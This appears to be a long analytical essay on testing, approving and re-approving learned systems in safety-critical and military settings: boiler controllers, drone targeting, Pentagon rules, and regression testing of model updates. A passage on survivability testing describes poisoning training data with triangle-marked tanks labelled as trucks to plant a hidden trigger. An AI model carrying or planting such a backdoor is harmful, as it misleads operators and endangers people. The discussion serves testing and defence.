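Suppose an operator wants a neural network to control the fuel and air supply to a power station boiler. The boiler already has a conventional protection system of the kind ISA (2024) describes, in which sensors measure the pressure and a safety controller shuts a valve if the pressure exceeds a limit. The network has no connection to this system and cannot change the limit.

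The protection system is SIL 2 and fails once in 500 demands. With the old controller, the pressure reached the limit once in ten years:

dangerous events per year = 1/10 × 1/500 = 1/5,000

The network saves fuel by running closer to the limit, and reaches it once a year:

dangerous events per year = 1 × 1/500 = 1/500

The danger is now ten times greater, although nobody has changed the protection system. Under TR 5469, the network is at usage level C because it changes how often the protection system has to act. If that system had to act more than once a year, IEC 61508 would also require the engineers to reassess it as one in frequent use, with a limit on failures per hour.

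The engineers could restore the original risk with a SIL 3 protection system that fails once in 5,000 demands. Or they could add a simple conventional limiter to keep the network's commands further from the limit, and aim for one demand in ten years again. IEC 61508 does not allow a much better claim for a controller outside the safety system. The lowest rate anyone can claim is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

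The engineers would need about 30 years without a demand to prove a rate of one demand in ten years from experience, so at first they must rely on simulation and the limiter's design. Two or more demands in the first year would suggest they were wrong, because the chance of that at one demand in ten years is about one in 200. If it happens, they should switch back to the old controller and investigate.

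*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* describes a monitor that predicts where leaking gas will spread and shows the result to operators, while an independent conventional system handles emergency shutdown. The paper assigns the AI to level D. Level C seems more accurate, because an operator who trusts a wrong prediction may react late and have to rely more on the shutdown system.

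Whether the boiler controller is high-risk under the AI Act is less clear. The controller is meant to save fuel, whereas the Act's introduction describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. But the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people. The operator could argue that the protection system prevents this danger, which the calculation above shows is true only if demands on that system stay rare.

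A power grid is harder to protect than a boiler because shutting down is not always safe. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage caused power stations in Spain to disconnect one after another, and most of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. If 200 power stations ran copies of the same learned controller, one unusual voltage pattern could push all the stations to their limits at once, and each protection system would correctly disconnect its own station.

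## Military testing and approval

Armed forces generally approve their own weapons, whereas a manufacturer cannot approve its own airliner. In the United States, military weapons have no outside regulator like the FAA. The people who buy a new drone, check its safety, test it and sign its approvals all work for the Department of Defense or its contractors, though some are independent of the team that builds it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for example, reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, not to the army, navy or air force.

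Armed forces also accept risks that an airline would not, because holding back a weapon can lead to deaths too. An air defence battery cannot put off responding to an attack the way an airliner can wait for fog to clear. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires developers to minimise failures that could cause an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. It defines minimising as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not as getting the risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets".

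Enemies also adapt to the system. If an enemy learns that a drone recognises tanks by their hot engines, it will insulate the engines and put heaters in old buses as decoys. A failure rate measured before the war may be wrong within weeks, even though the network has not changed. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can only guess how an enemy will adapt.

### Four kinds of approval

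Suppose the air force buys an armed drone with a neural network that picks out tanks in camera images. The drone needs several approvals, which answer different questions:

| Approval | Main question | What it can establish about the network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Can the drone fly without endangering people below or other aircraft? | That a wrong output cannot make the drone unsafe to fly, if conventional software limits its commands | Whether the network recognises tanks |
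| System safety | What accidents could the drone cause, and who accepts the remaining risk? | Which of the network's errors are dangerous, and which safeguards limit them | How often the errors occur, unless someone has measured it |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary troops carry out the mission with it? | How well the network, drone and operators work together in the conditions tested | Rare failures and untested conditions |
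| Legal review | Can troops use it lawfully in the way commanders intend? | Whether a particular use is lawful, given the network's known performance | The performance itself |

The legal review depends heavily on the tests. The law of war forbids weapons that troops cannot direct at a specific military target, but it sets no maximum error rate for a classifier. Given the same test results, a lawyer might approve a drone for use in empty desert but reject it for use in a town, where there are far more buses that it could mistake for tanks.

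Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon twice. Before formal development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement and that the developer has a test plan. Before troops receive the weapon, they check that testers have assessed it in realistic conditions.

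The drone needs the senior review if it chooses tanks by itself after launch, but not if an operator chooses each tank, because it is then semi-autonomous. The directive exempts some defensive weapons, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles attacking a crewed ship. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

### Accepting a risk in writing

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 American military standard for system safety. Engineers list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, and combine the two ratings into a risk level from low to high. The programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a high risk must go to the service's top acquisition official for acceptance.

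As in civil aviation, engineers cannot easily estimate how likely software is to fail. MIL-STD-882E therefore looks at how much control the software has. Where a failure could kill someone, the main grades are:

| Role of the software | Criticality index | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety tests |
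| Acts by itself, but leaves time to intervene | 1 | The same |
| Needs someone to complete the command, and has independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without analysis of code |
| Only supplies information for a decision | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and do in-depth safety tests |

For a drone that attacks by itself, the index is 1 even if an operator can call off the attack. The team must then analyse the code, but they can learn little from it about a network whose behaviour depends on its weights.

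In civil aviation, a developer who cannot meet an objective has to find another way to satisfy its purpose. MIL-STD-882E also allows required work to be left out if an official accepts the risk. When a team omits work that software criticality index 1 requires, it records the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or ask for the risk to be accepted. An official can therefore approve a learned component that nobody fully understands. Accepting the risk is sensible when the alternative is worse, and it shows who is responsible, but it adds no information about how the network will behave.

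### Test plans and requirements

Military testing has two main stages. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still changing the design, and operational testing uses ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense published guidebooks for the first stage in 2025. One of them, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because testers cannot safely generalise from particular results. It advises involving testers from the start and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof. It also distinguishes machine learning from older AI with human-written rules, which it treats as ordinary software.

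The Department of Defense's later guidebook on autonomous systems warns that requirements are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. "Recognise enemy tanks" would be an example. A testable version might require the network to mark 95% of six named types of tank from two kilometres, by day and night, and no more than 2% of other vehicles. If the requirement doesn't specify whether a burnt-out tank counts as a tank, the people labelling the images will have to decide, and they may disagree.

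The same guidebook points out that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A pilot who sees a school bus can hold fire even if the requirements never mentioned buses. An autonomous drone can do so only if someone thought of buses during its development or the network happens to handle them correctly.

### Keeping some data secret

Operational testing has its own rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It requires four sets of data for a learned component:

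| Data set | Use | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the weights | Yes |
| Validation | Comparing versions and choosing settings | Yes |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging performance in military use | No |

Keeping the last set secret matters even if the developer is honest. Suppose a team has 20 equally good versions of a network, each right 90% of the time, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 91.8% by luck alone. The team will naturally choose that version and report its score. On images the team has never used, that version will score about 90%, its true accuracy.

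The independent test set must resemble real operations and include familiar cases, new kinds of cases, and some faulty inputs. A trusted agent helps the testers choose and maintain it. According to the manual, the set should also grow. New images are needed because each time testers report a failure, the developer learns what to train on, and the old images become less independent. For example, a report that the drone missed tanks under camouflage nets tells the developer to train on camouflage nets.

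The manual suggests judging whether test data are adequate by how much they differ from the training data and by which combinations of features they lack that occur where the system will be used. Developers may have to supply a data card, which explains where the data came from, and a model card, which describes what the model can and cannot do. Testers should get access to the trained weights and training data, and the manual tells them to help write this access into the contract, since a supplier could otherwise refuse it.

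### Why a good score can be misleading

The manual lists three basic measures for a model. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Recall is the share of real tanks that the network marks. Precision is the share of marked vehicles that really are tanks. Suppose the network marks 95% of tanks and 2% of other vehicles, both in the test and in war:

| | Test set | In use |
|---|---|---|
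| Tanks | 500 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 9,900 |
| Tanks marked | 475 | 95 |
| Other vehicles marked | 10 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 97.9% | 32.4% |

The network has the same error rates in both columns, and its accuracy is higher in use. Yet two out of three vehicles it marks as tanks in use are not tanks, because tanks are rare there. Testers should measure the two error rates separately, just as they should test a pedestrian detector separately on day and night images. They should then calculate precision for each place where commanders might use the drone.

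### Trials with operators

A weapon can perform badly even if its network performs well, so the Department of Defense's manual requires tests of the whole system, including the operators and any changes made to fit the network onto the drone's computer. Testers measure workload and response times. They check whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.

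Suppose operators review every vehicle in the "in use" column above. If they reject 90% of the wrongly marked vehicles and 5% of the tanks, they will approve attacks on about 90 tanks and 20 other vehicles, so 18% of the attacks will be mistakes. If they are tired or rushed and reject only half of the wrongly marked vehicles, 52% of the attacks will be mistakes, even though the network is the same. An approval based on the 18% figure would not be valid for a unit whose operators are tired or rushed.

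Field trials also have to be small. If a system completed 40 independent flights without attacking a wrong vehicle, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that such attacks happen on no more than about 7% of flights. Testers therefore combine field trials with simulation and results from earlier stages. The manual requires them to validate the simulations and state which data are artificial.

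Survivability and lethality tests must include attacks on the AI itself. An enemy might disguise a vehicle to evade the network, query the model to learn how it behaves, or poison its training data. For example, it could add images of tanks marked with a small yellow triangle and labelled as trucks. The trained network might then recognise every tank in the test set but fail to recognise any tank with a yellow triangle. Ordinary testing would miss this unless the test set happened to include the triangle, which is one reason testers need to know where the training data came from.

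For a major weapon programme, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must report to Congress before full production on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon is effective. A critical report can embarrass the department, but it does not legally stop the weapon. The manual sets no pass mark either. Directive 3000.09 requires the department's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

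### New operating states

Directive 3000.09 also covers changes made after the first operational tests. Testers must check that a change has not damaged critical safety features, using automated tools where possible. During this regression testing, they must also look for new "operating states". If the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation calls for it, they test each new or revised state separately, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system.

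The directive defines an operating state as a "variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For conventional software, this definition is fairly clear. A drone might have five modes: standby, search, track, attack and return. Engineers can list which of the 20 possible moves from one mode to another the software allows. If a programmer adds a sixth mode, there is clearly something new to test.

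The definition doesn't work nearly as well for the network. Suppose its memory consists of 100 numbers carried from one image to the next. Even if engineers record only whether each number is positive, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, and most have no meaning that anyone could write down.

Retraining makes the problem worse. If the five modes are the states, retraining creates no new state, so a dangerous change can get through with little extra testing. For example, the network may now mistake a white van for a tank when it used to ignore the van. If the network's internal numbers are the states, retraining may change all of them, and testers have to start again. Doing so every time an engineer improves the network may cost too much.

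A reasonable compromise is to test each mode under each combination of outside conditions. If three modes use the network, and the developer lists 12 combinations of light, weather and background, there are 36 states to test. Running 300 independent trials in each would take 10,800 trials, which is feasible with recorded or simulated images, and would support a failure rate of at most 1% in each state. The list will still omit any tactics the enemy develops later.

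The directive also requires evidence that developers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly with new data. Quick reprogramming is the best way to counter a new decoy, but it makes test results out of date sooner.

### Britain's approach

Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, from steering missiles to summarising reports. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer serious ones to more senior people. Existing British safety rules, including the requirement for a safety case, still apply.

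JSP 936 applies broadly, which avoids arguments about whether something counts as a weapon. An American team whose system falls outside the American manual has to work out which rules apply. However, the manual is more specific about how to test. For example, it requires data that the developer never sees. A British team could adopt that method without any change to JSP 936.

Britain has also separated the people who approve military aircraft from those who fly them. After Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash, the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority is still part of the ministry, but it is separate from the squadrons and project teams it can challenge.

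### A language model in the targeting process

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps American commanders find and choose targets, fits these rules worst and is already in use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

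Claude does not fire anything, and people approve the strikes. But its mistakes could contribute to far more deaths than those of a single drone. The main rules treat it as follows:

| Rule | How it applies to a language model in Maven |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covers weapon systems. Software that suggests and ranks targets for a person is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review |
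| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Excludes generative AI |
| AI guidebook | Leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions |
| Autonomy guidebook | Excludes decision aids that take no physical action |
| MIL-STD-882E | Requires less analysis of software that only informs a decision |

Each of these choices is understandable, but together they leave a model that helps choose 1,000 targets with less specific test guidance than a camera that recognises tanks. The manual excludes generative AI, for example, because the Pentagon did not think its procedures for testing generative AI were mature.

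Such a model is difficult to test because many of its tasks have no single correct answer. Two good officers might rank the same 50 targets differently. Testers can still measure parts of the task. They could check whether every coordinate matches a source document, or hide a report among the inputs saying that a building now houses a school and see whether the model mentions it. Because the wording and order of the input can affect the answer, they would have to repeat each case many times.

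Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures show how much reliability depends on the task, but they are not error rates for target lists. A model that works from intelligence reports may do much better than one answering from memory, or it may repeat errors in the reports, and only tests on the actual task would show which.

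The main safeguard is the person who approves each target. If each approval takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day require seven people on duty around the clock. If each takes two hours, they require 83. The speed of the campaign alone therefore doesn't show that people approved targets carelessly. Judging that requires knowing how long they had for each target and whether they could check the model's output against anything else. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

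The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

### Speed against test capacity

The Pentagon has been moving towards faster approval. Its AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracts and hiring unless Congress has written them into law. The strategy also called for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Kane and Chaudhry write that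 assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars, but that the memorandum assigns it no office or funding.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the department's main independent test office, to reduce the office to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

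The Pentagon argues that delay is also dangerous. Suppose drones attack a base twice a week. The present defences stop 60% of the attacks, and a new system with a learned component would stop 90%. If testing takes six months, about 16 attacks will get through that the new system would have stopped. A tester who considers only the harm from the system's own mistakes will overlook those attacks. Many of the old rules also had little to do with safety. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the current approach, agree that removing such barriers was long overdue.

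But without tests, the 90% figure is the supplier's estimate, and nobody knows how often the new system would shoot at friendly aircraft. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because troops stop trusting a model whose weaknesses no one has identified and then work around it. They note that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment.

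The critics have the better argument about testing capacity. Much of a six-month delay may be spent waiting for a test range, labelled data or a qualified analyst. More testers could shorten the delay without weakening the evidence. Cutting the test office makes sense only if its work was mostly unnecessary or someone else will do it, and NSPM-11 does not assign the work to anyone.

### What Congress proposed

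Congress had already taken up some of these problems in its 2026 defence act. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable provisions.

On 8 June 2026, Democratic U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). It would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the tests of new operating states, so the Pentagon could no longer drop these requirements by rewriting its own policy. It would also require reviews of AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, both before development and before use. Approvals would last three years.

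The Coons-Reed bill sorts systems into two risk levels. For weapons, the level depends on the danger to human life. For other AI capabilities, it depends on whether the system uses protected personal data or whether its failure would severely affect its mission. The danger to civilians would therefore not be enough to place a targeting model in the higher level if it wrongly listed schools, though the damage to its mission might be. The bill requires the same reviews for both levels, so the levels make little difference to testing.

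The bill has an exception for weapons that no one continuously monitors. After a review, the Secretary of Defense could use one if it is safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This standard is fair in principle, but applying it would require measured failure rates for the weapon and its alternatives in the same conditions.

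The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the 2027 defence act. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters, so recording them would reveal problems sooner. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee had sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying models rapidly and updating the policy on autonomous systems.

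The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. Its part on research and testing keeps several provisions on test capacity, covering deputy directors for the operational test office, the availability of that office's annual reports, a test repository, regional test hubs, and an alternative test pathway for selected programmes. This part does not show what happened to the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, because Coons and Reed wrote theirs as a change to acquisition law and the House subcommittee put its AI sections under cyberspace.

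The regional hubs could ease the shortage of places to test, but Congress has to fund them in a separate appropriations act, because a defence authorisation act does not provide money.

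## Approving a model again after it changes

An approval applies to one version of a system. Engineers can keep most of the old evidence when they change a few lines of conventional software, but they may have to collect nearly all of it again after retraining a neural network.

### Tracing a change through the code

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer wants its ground spoiler software to treat the wheels as turning fast enough at 60 knots instead of 72. Its engineers would do a change impact analysis, roughly as follows:

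1. Find the requirement that contains the figure, and ask the safety assessors whether the new value affects their assessment.
2. Follow the traceability links from that requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.
3. Look for other code that uses the result, such as the automatic brakes, and check whether the change affects timing or memory.
4. Update and rerun the tests for all of this code, then repeat a selection of the others in case the analysis missed something.

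If 40 of the program's 2,000 tests involve wheel speed, the other 1,960 results remain valid, because the code they cover is the same and does not depend on the part that changed.

Suppose the developer of a drone that recognises tanks adds 500 images of tanks under camouflage nets and retrains the network. No traceability link connects camouflage nets to particular weights, and training may change every weight. Changing even one weight can alter the output for many inputs. The two-neuron network used earlier has the output max(0, x − y) + max(0, x + y − 1). To raise the output at (0.5, 0) from 0.5 to 0.6, an engineer could multiply the first term by 1.2, but this would change the output wherever x is greater than y, which is half of all inputs between 0 and 1. An accurate impact analysis of a retrained network would therefore normally list every test as needing to be repeated.

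The Safety Net design for collision avoidance is a partial exception. Engineers can correct an entry in its small table without changing the answer for any other entry, as long as they don't change the networks.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

Suppose the old model is right on 95% of cases and the new one on 96%. In the worst case, the new model fixes every old mistake and makes entirely new ones:

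| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 91% | 4% | 95% |
| Old model wrong | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Total | 96% | 4% | 100% |

At worst, the 4% of cases that the new model fails on are all ones the old model handled correctly. At best, the new model fails only where the old model also failed, and nothing gets worse. Each model's accuracy is the same in both situations, so testers have to compare the models case by case.

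Researchers call a newly wrong answer a negative flip. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier twice on the same images, changing only the random starting weights. The error rate was about 30% both times, but the second network got 6.44% of the images wrong that the first had got right. If the two networks' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%. If errors overlapped to the same degree in the example, the 96% model would newly fail on about 120 cases in 10,000 and newly succeed on 220.

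The table below shows the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong. The language model results come from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) and *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026). In the second study, models judged how relevant passages were to search queries.

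| Update | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier trained again | Photographs | About 0 | 9.2% |
| Classifier replaced by a larger one | Photographs | +4.4 | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Search relevance | Less than +1 | About 5% |
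| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Search relevance | About −21 | About 48% |

The Mistral figure is extreme partly because the old model had solved only 449 of 5,000 problems, and the new one failed 248 of those. The last two percentages, 2.3% and 28.0%, must be shares of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe them as shares of previously correct judgements. Losing 28% of the correct judgements would lower accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by about 21.

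None of these tasks is a safety function, and the rates vary too much to predict the rate for a new system. But they show that a model can score higher on average after a change and still have many new failures.

### Freezing the model or protecting what works

The simplest response is to freeze the model. This works where conditions hardly change, but a drone's frozen model would keep missing tanks under camouflage nets for as long as the enemy used the nets.

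If the developer does retrain, testers can keep a protected regression set of cases that the old model handled correctly and where a new failure would be dangerous. For the drone, these might be 3,000 independent images of buses. If the new version mistakes none of them for tanks, the testers can be 95% confident that it makes this mistake on at most one in 1,000 of the buses the old model got right. The developer must not train on these images, and the result covers only the kinds of bus and conditions they show.

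A language model may answer the same question differently on each run, so one changed answer after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asks each version of a model the same 2,000 questions ten times each, and counts a change as reliable only if it is larger than run-to-run variation would normally produce.

The testers also need to repeat any attacks and proofs on the new model. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model can still classify an image correctly but lose the old model's resistance to small changes to that image.

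Developers can train a new model to make fewer errors on inputs the old one got right. Keeping the old data is not enough, since *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds many of these errors, called negative flips, after training on old and new data together. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs, and made it six times as large on images the old network had classified correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging 16 networks in each version cut negative flips to 1.70%, but takes about 16 times as much computing to run.

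Adding categories is riskier. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of categories from 500 to 1,000, the new network lost about 10% of the correct answers on the original 500. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new categories leave less room between the old ones, so even confident answers can change. A developer who teaches the drone to recognise a new type of truck should test it again on all the tanks.

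### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers make some updates without a full approval each time. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some other changes still need a new application.

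According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. A similar plan for the drone might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new images of the same six types of tank, with the same camera and network design |
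| Method | The new version must mark at least 95% of tanks and no more than 2% of other vehicles in every listed condition, with no new failures on the protected images. Otherwise the old version stays in use. |
| Impact | How each change could affect operators, and how several changes could add up |

A new camera, a new type of target or permission to attack without an operator would fall outside the plan.

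The main advantage of a written plan for updates is that the developer has to commit to the tests before seeing the results. But a badly written plan could let safety decline slowly. If each version's tank detection rate may be half a percentage point lower than the previous version's, ten updates could lower it by five points, so the plan should compare every version with the one the authority originally approved. It should also limit how many times a developer can try to pass. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

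Model changes are harder to plan for in weapons than in medical devices. A plan can allow retraining against new decoys, but nobody can collect test images of a decoy before the enemy invents it.

### Releasing in stages

The developer can first run the new model alongside the old one without letting the new one act. In the example with 120 newly wrong and 220 newly right answers, people could find all 340 by checking only the cases where the two models disagree. They would miss the roughly 280 mistakes that both models make.

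The next stage might be to use the changed model in a small part of the fleet. If ten drones each fly one mission a day for 30 days without a serious failure, the 300 missions support a serious failure rate of at most 1% per mission, provided they are independent and typical of later use.

The team also needs a way to return to the old version, but going back is another change that can introduce errors. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of judgements newly wrong, while moving back made 21.8% newly wrong. Operators who have come to rely on the new model's strengths would need a warning.

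### Detecting drift

Even an unchanged model can get worse through distribution shift in service, which engineers call drift. A simple test counts how often the network is unsure of its answer:

1. During approval, the developer sets a confidence threshold and finds that the network's top score falls below it for 10% of vehicles.
2. In service, software counts the low scores among each day's 1,000 vehicles. If nothing has changed, the count averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5.
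3. The team chooses a count that will trigger an alarm, for example 120 (about two standard deviations above average) or 129 (about three).
4. After an alarm, analysts look at that day's images to find the cause.

A lower limit detects drift sooner but raises more false alarms:

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if low scores rise to 11% | Average delay if they rise to 12% |
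|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 45 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 129 or more | 18 months | 30 days | 5 days |

These figures assume that the vehicles are independent. One long convoy in fog could trigger a false alarm under either limit.

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the network may still be handling them correctly. Errors made with high confidence are worse because they may raise no alarm, as when a good decoy gets a high score. To detect them, the team has to compare the network's answers with the truth, which may take a long time to establish.

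Suppose analysts confirm the identity of 50 vehicles a week, each three weeks after a drone identified it, and the drone's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test on 400 confirmed cases has about a three in four chance of detecting the increase. Those cases take eight weeks to collect, and the last results arrive three weeks later, so the drone could make twice as many mistakes for 11 weeks before the test can be run.

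### When a supplier changes the model

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that the behaviour of an application built on a general-purpose language model can change without notice when an outside supplier updates the model. It recommends fixing the model version where possible, rerunning the tests after every update, and keeping "canary" test cases whose answers reveal a change.

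Canary cases can detect small changes in a model. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made 2.3% of relevance judgements newly wrong. If a user ran 200 similar cases every day, an unannounced update of that size would have a 99% chance of turning at least one correct answer wrong. The method works only if the unchanged model repeats its answers reliably, and it cannot show whether a change is dangerous.

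Testers need to approve a model together with its instructions, the tools it can use, the documents it can search and the settings that control how it chooses words, because all of these can alter its answers. Yu and colleagues tested the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini with two sets of instructions. On one collection of queries, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% with the first set and rose from 39% to 45% with the second, so approving the new model regardless of its instructions would have been a mistake.

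The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't define a material change. A supplier might think that new safety instructions or a faster server are too minor to report, so contracts should list which changes need approval.

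The Pentagon has replaced whole models. After its dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, it began moving its classified work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said on 10 September that about 90% had moved, including all the work on the Maven targeting system (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok much faster. This feedback is useful, but users can prefer a model that invents more coordinates if its mistakes are hard to notice, so approving the replacement for targeting would require error rates for both models on the same cases.

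### What testers can do in 30 days

The Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, set the 30-day rule in a strategy issued on 9 January. Under the strategy, the department's AI office must arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying models. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 also requires deployment within a month, but the published text of NSPM-11 gives no deadline beyond "without delay".

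The wording allows time for testing, since a supplier could make every model available within 30 days while commanders kept an older one for targeting. But elsewhere the strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has called barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks".

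The strategy's Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, could apparently waive Directive 3000.09 or the manual that requires a secret test set, because both are department policy, not law. A waiver may be sensible when the test it removes duplicates another. But if it removes the only test that compares the old model with the new one, nobody will know which answers have got worse.

Thirty days is enough for some tests and far too short for others:

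| Question | Possible in 30 days | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model lost correct answers? | Run 100,000 stored cases several times | Cases that nobody stored |
| Do known attacks work? | Rerun a library of attacks, and let a red team adapt some | What a patient enemy could find |
| How often are its written answers seriously wrong? | Have three experts mark 3,000 answers, at ten minutes each | Failure rates well below one in 1,000 |
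| Do operators notice its mistakes? | A few hundred short trials | Whether they grow careless after months |
| Does it work in other seasons? | Recorded and simulated images | Performance in real conditions |
| Do its predictions prove right? | Past cases with known outcomes | New cases whose outcomes take months |

A June executive order asks developers to voluntarily give up to 30 days of early access to some models before release, according to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*. That access is for assessing cyber capabilities, but similar access for testing military tasks would double the time testers have. NSPM-11 also ordered officials to submit standard test methods, including some for systems already in use, by 3 October.

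The number of releases may be a bigger problem than the deadline. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash in three and a half months in 2026, or about one every five weeks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon's general AI portal has offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok since 31 August. If all three suppliers released models at Google's rate, testers would receive a new one about every 12 days. They could keep up using automatic tests, but not if every version needed expert marking or operator trials for every use.

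A reasonable compromise would be to allow new models for low-risk office work within 30 days, and keep using the approved version for targeting until the slower tests are complete. Suppliers would have to keep old versions available. The strategy's requirement for modular systems would help, because modularity makes models easier to remove as well as install.

### When an approval should expire

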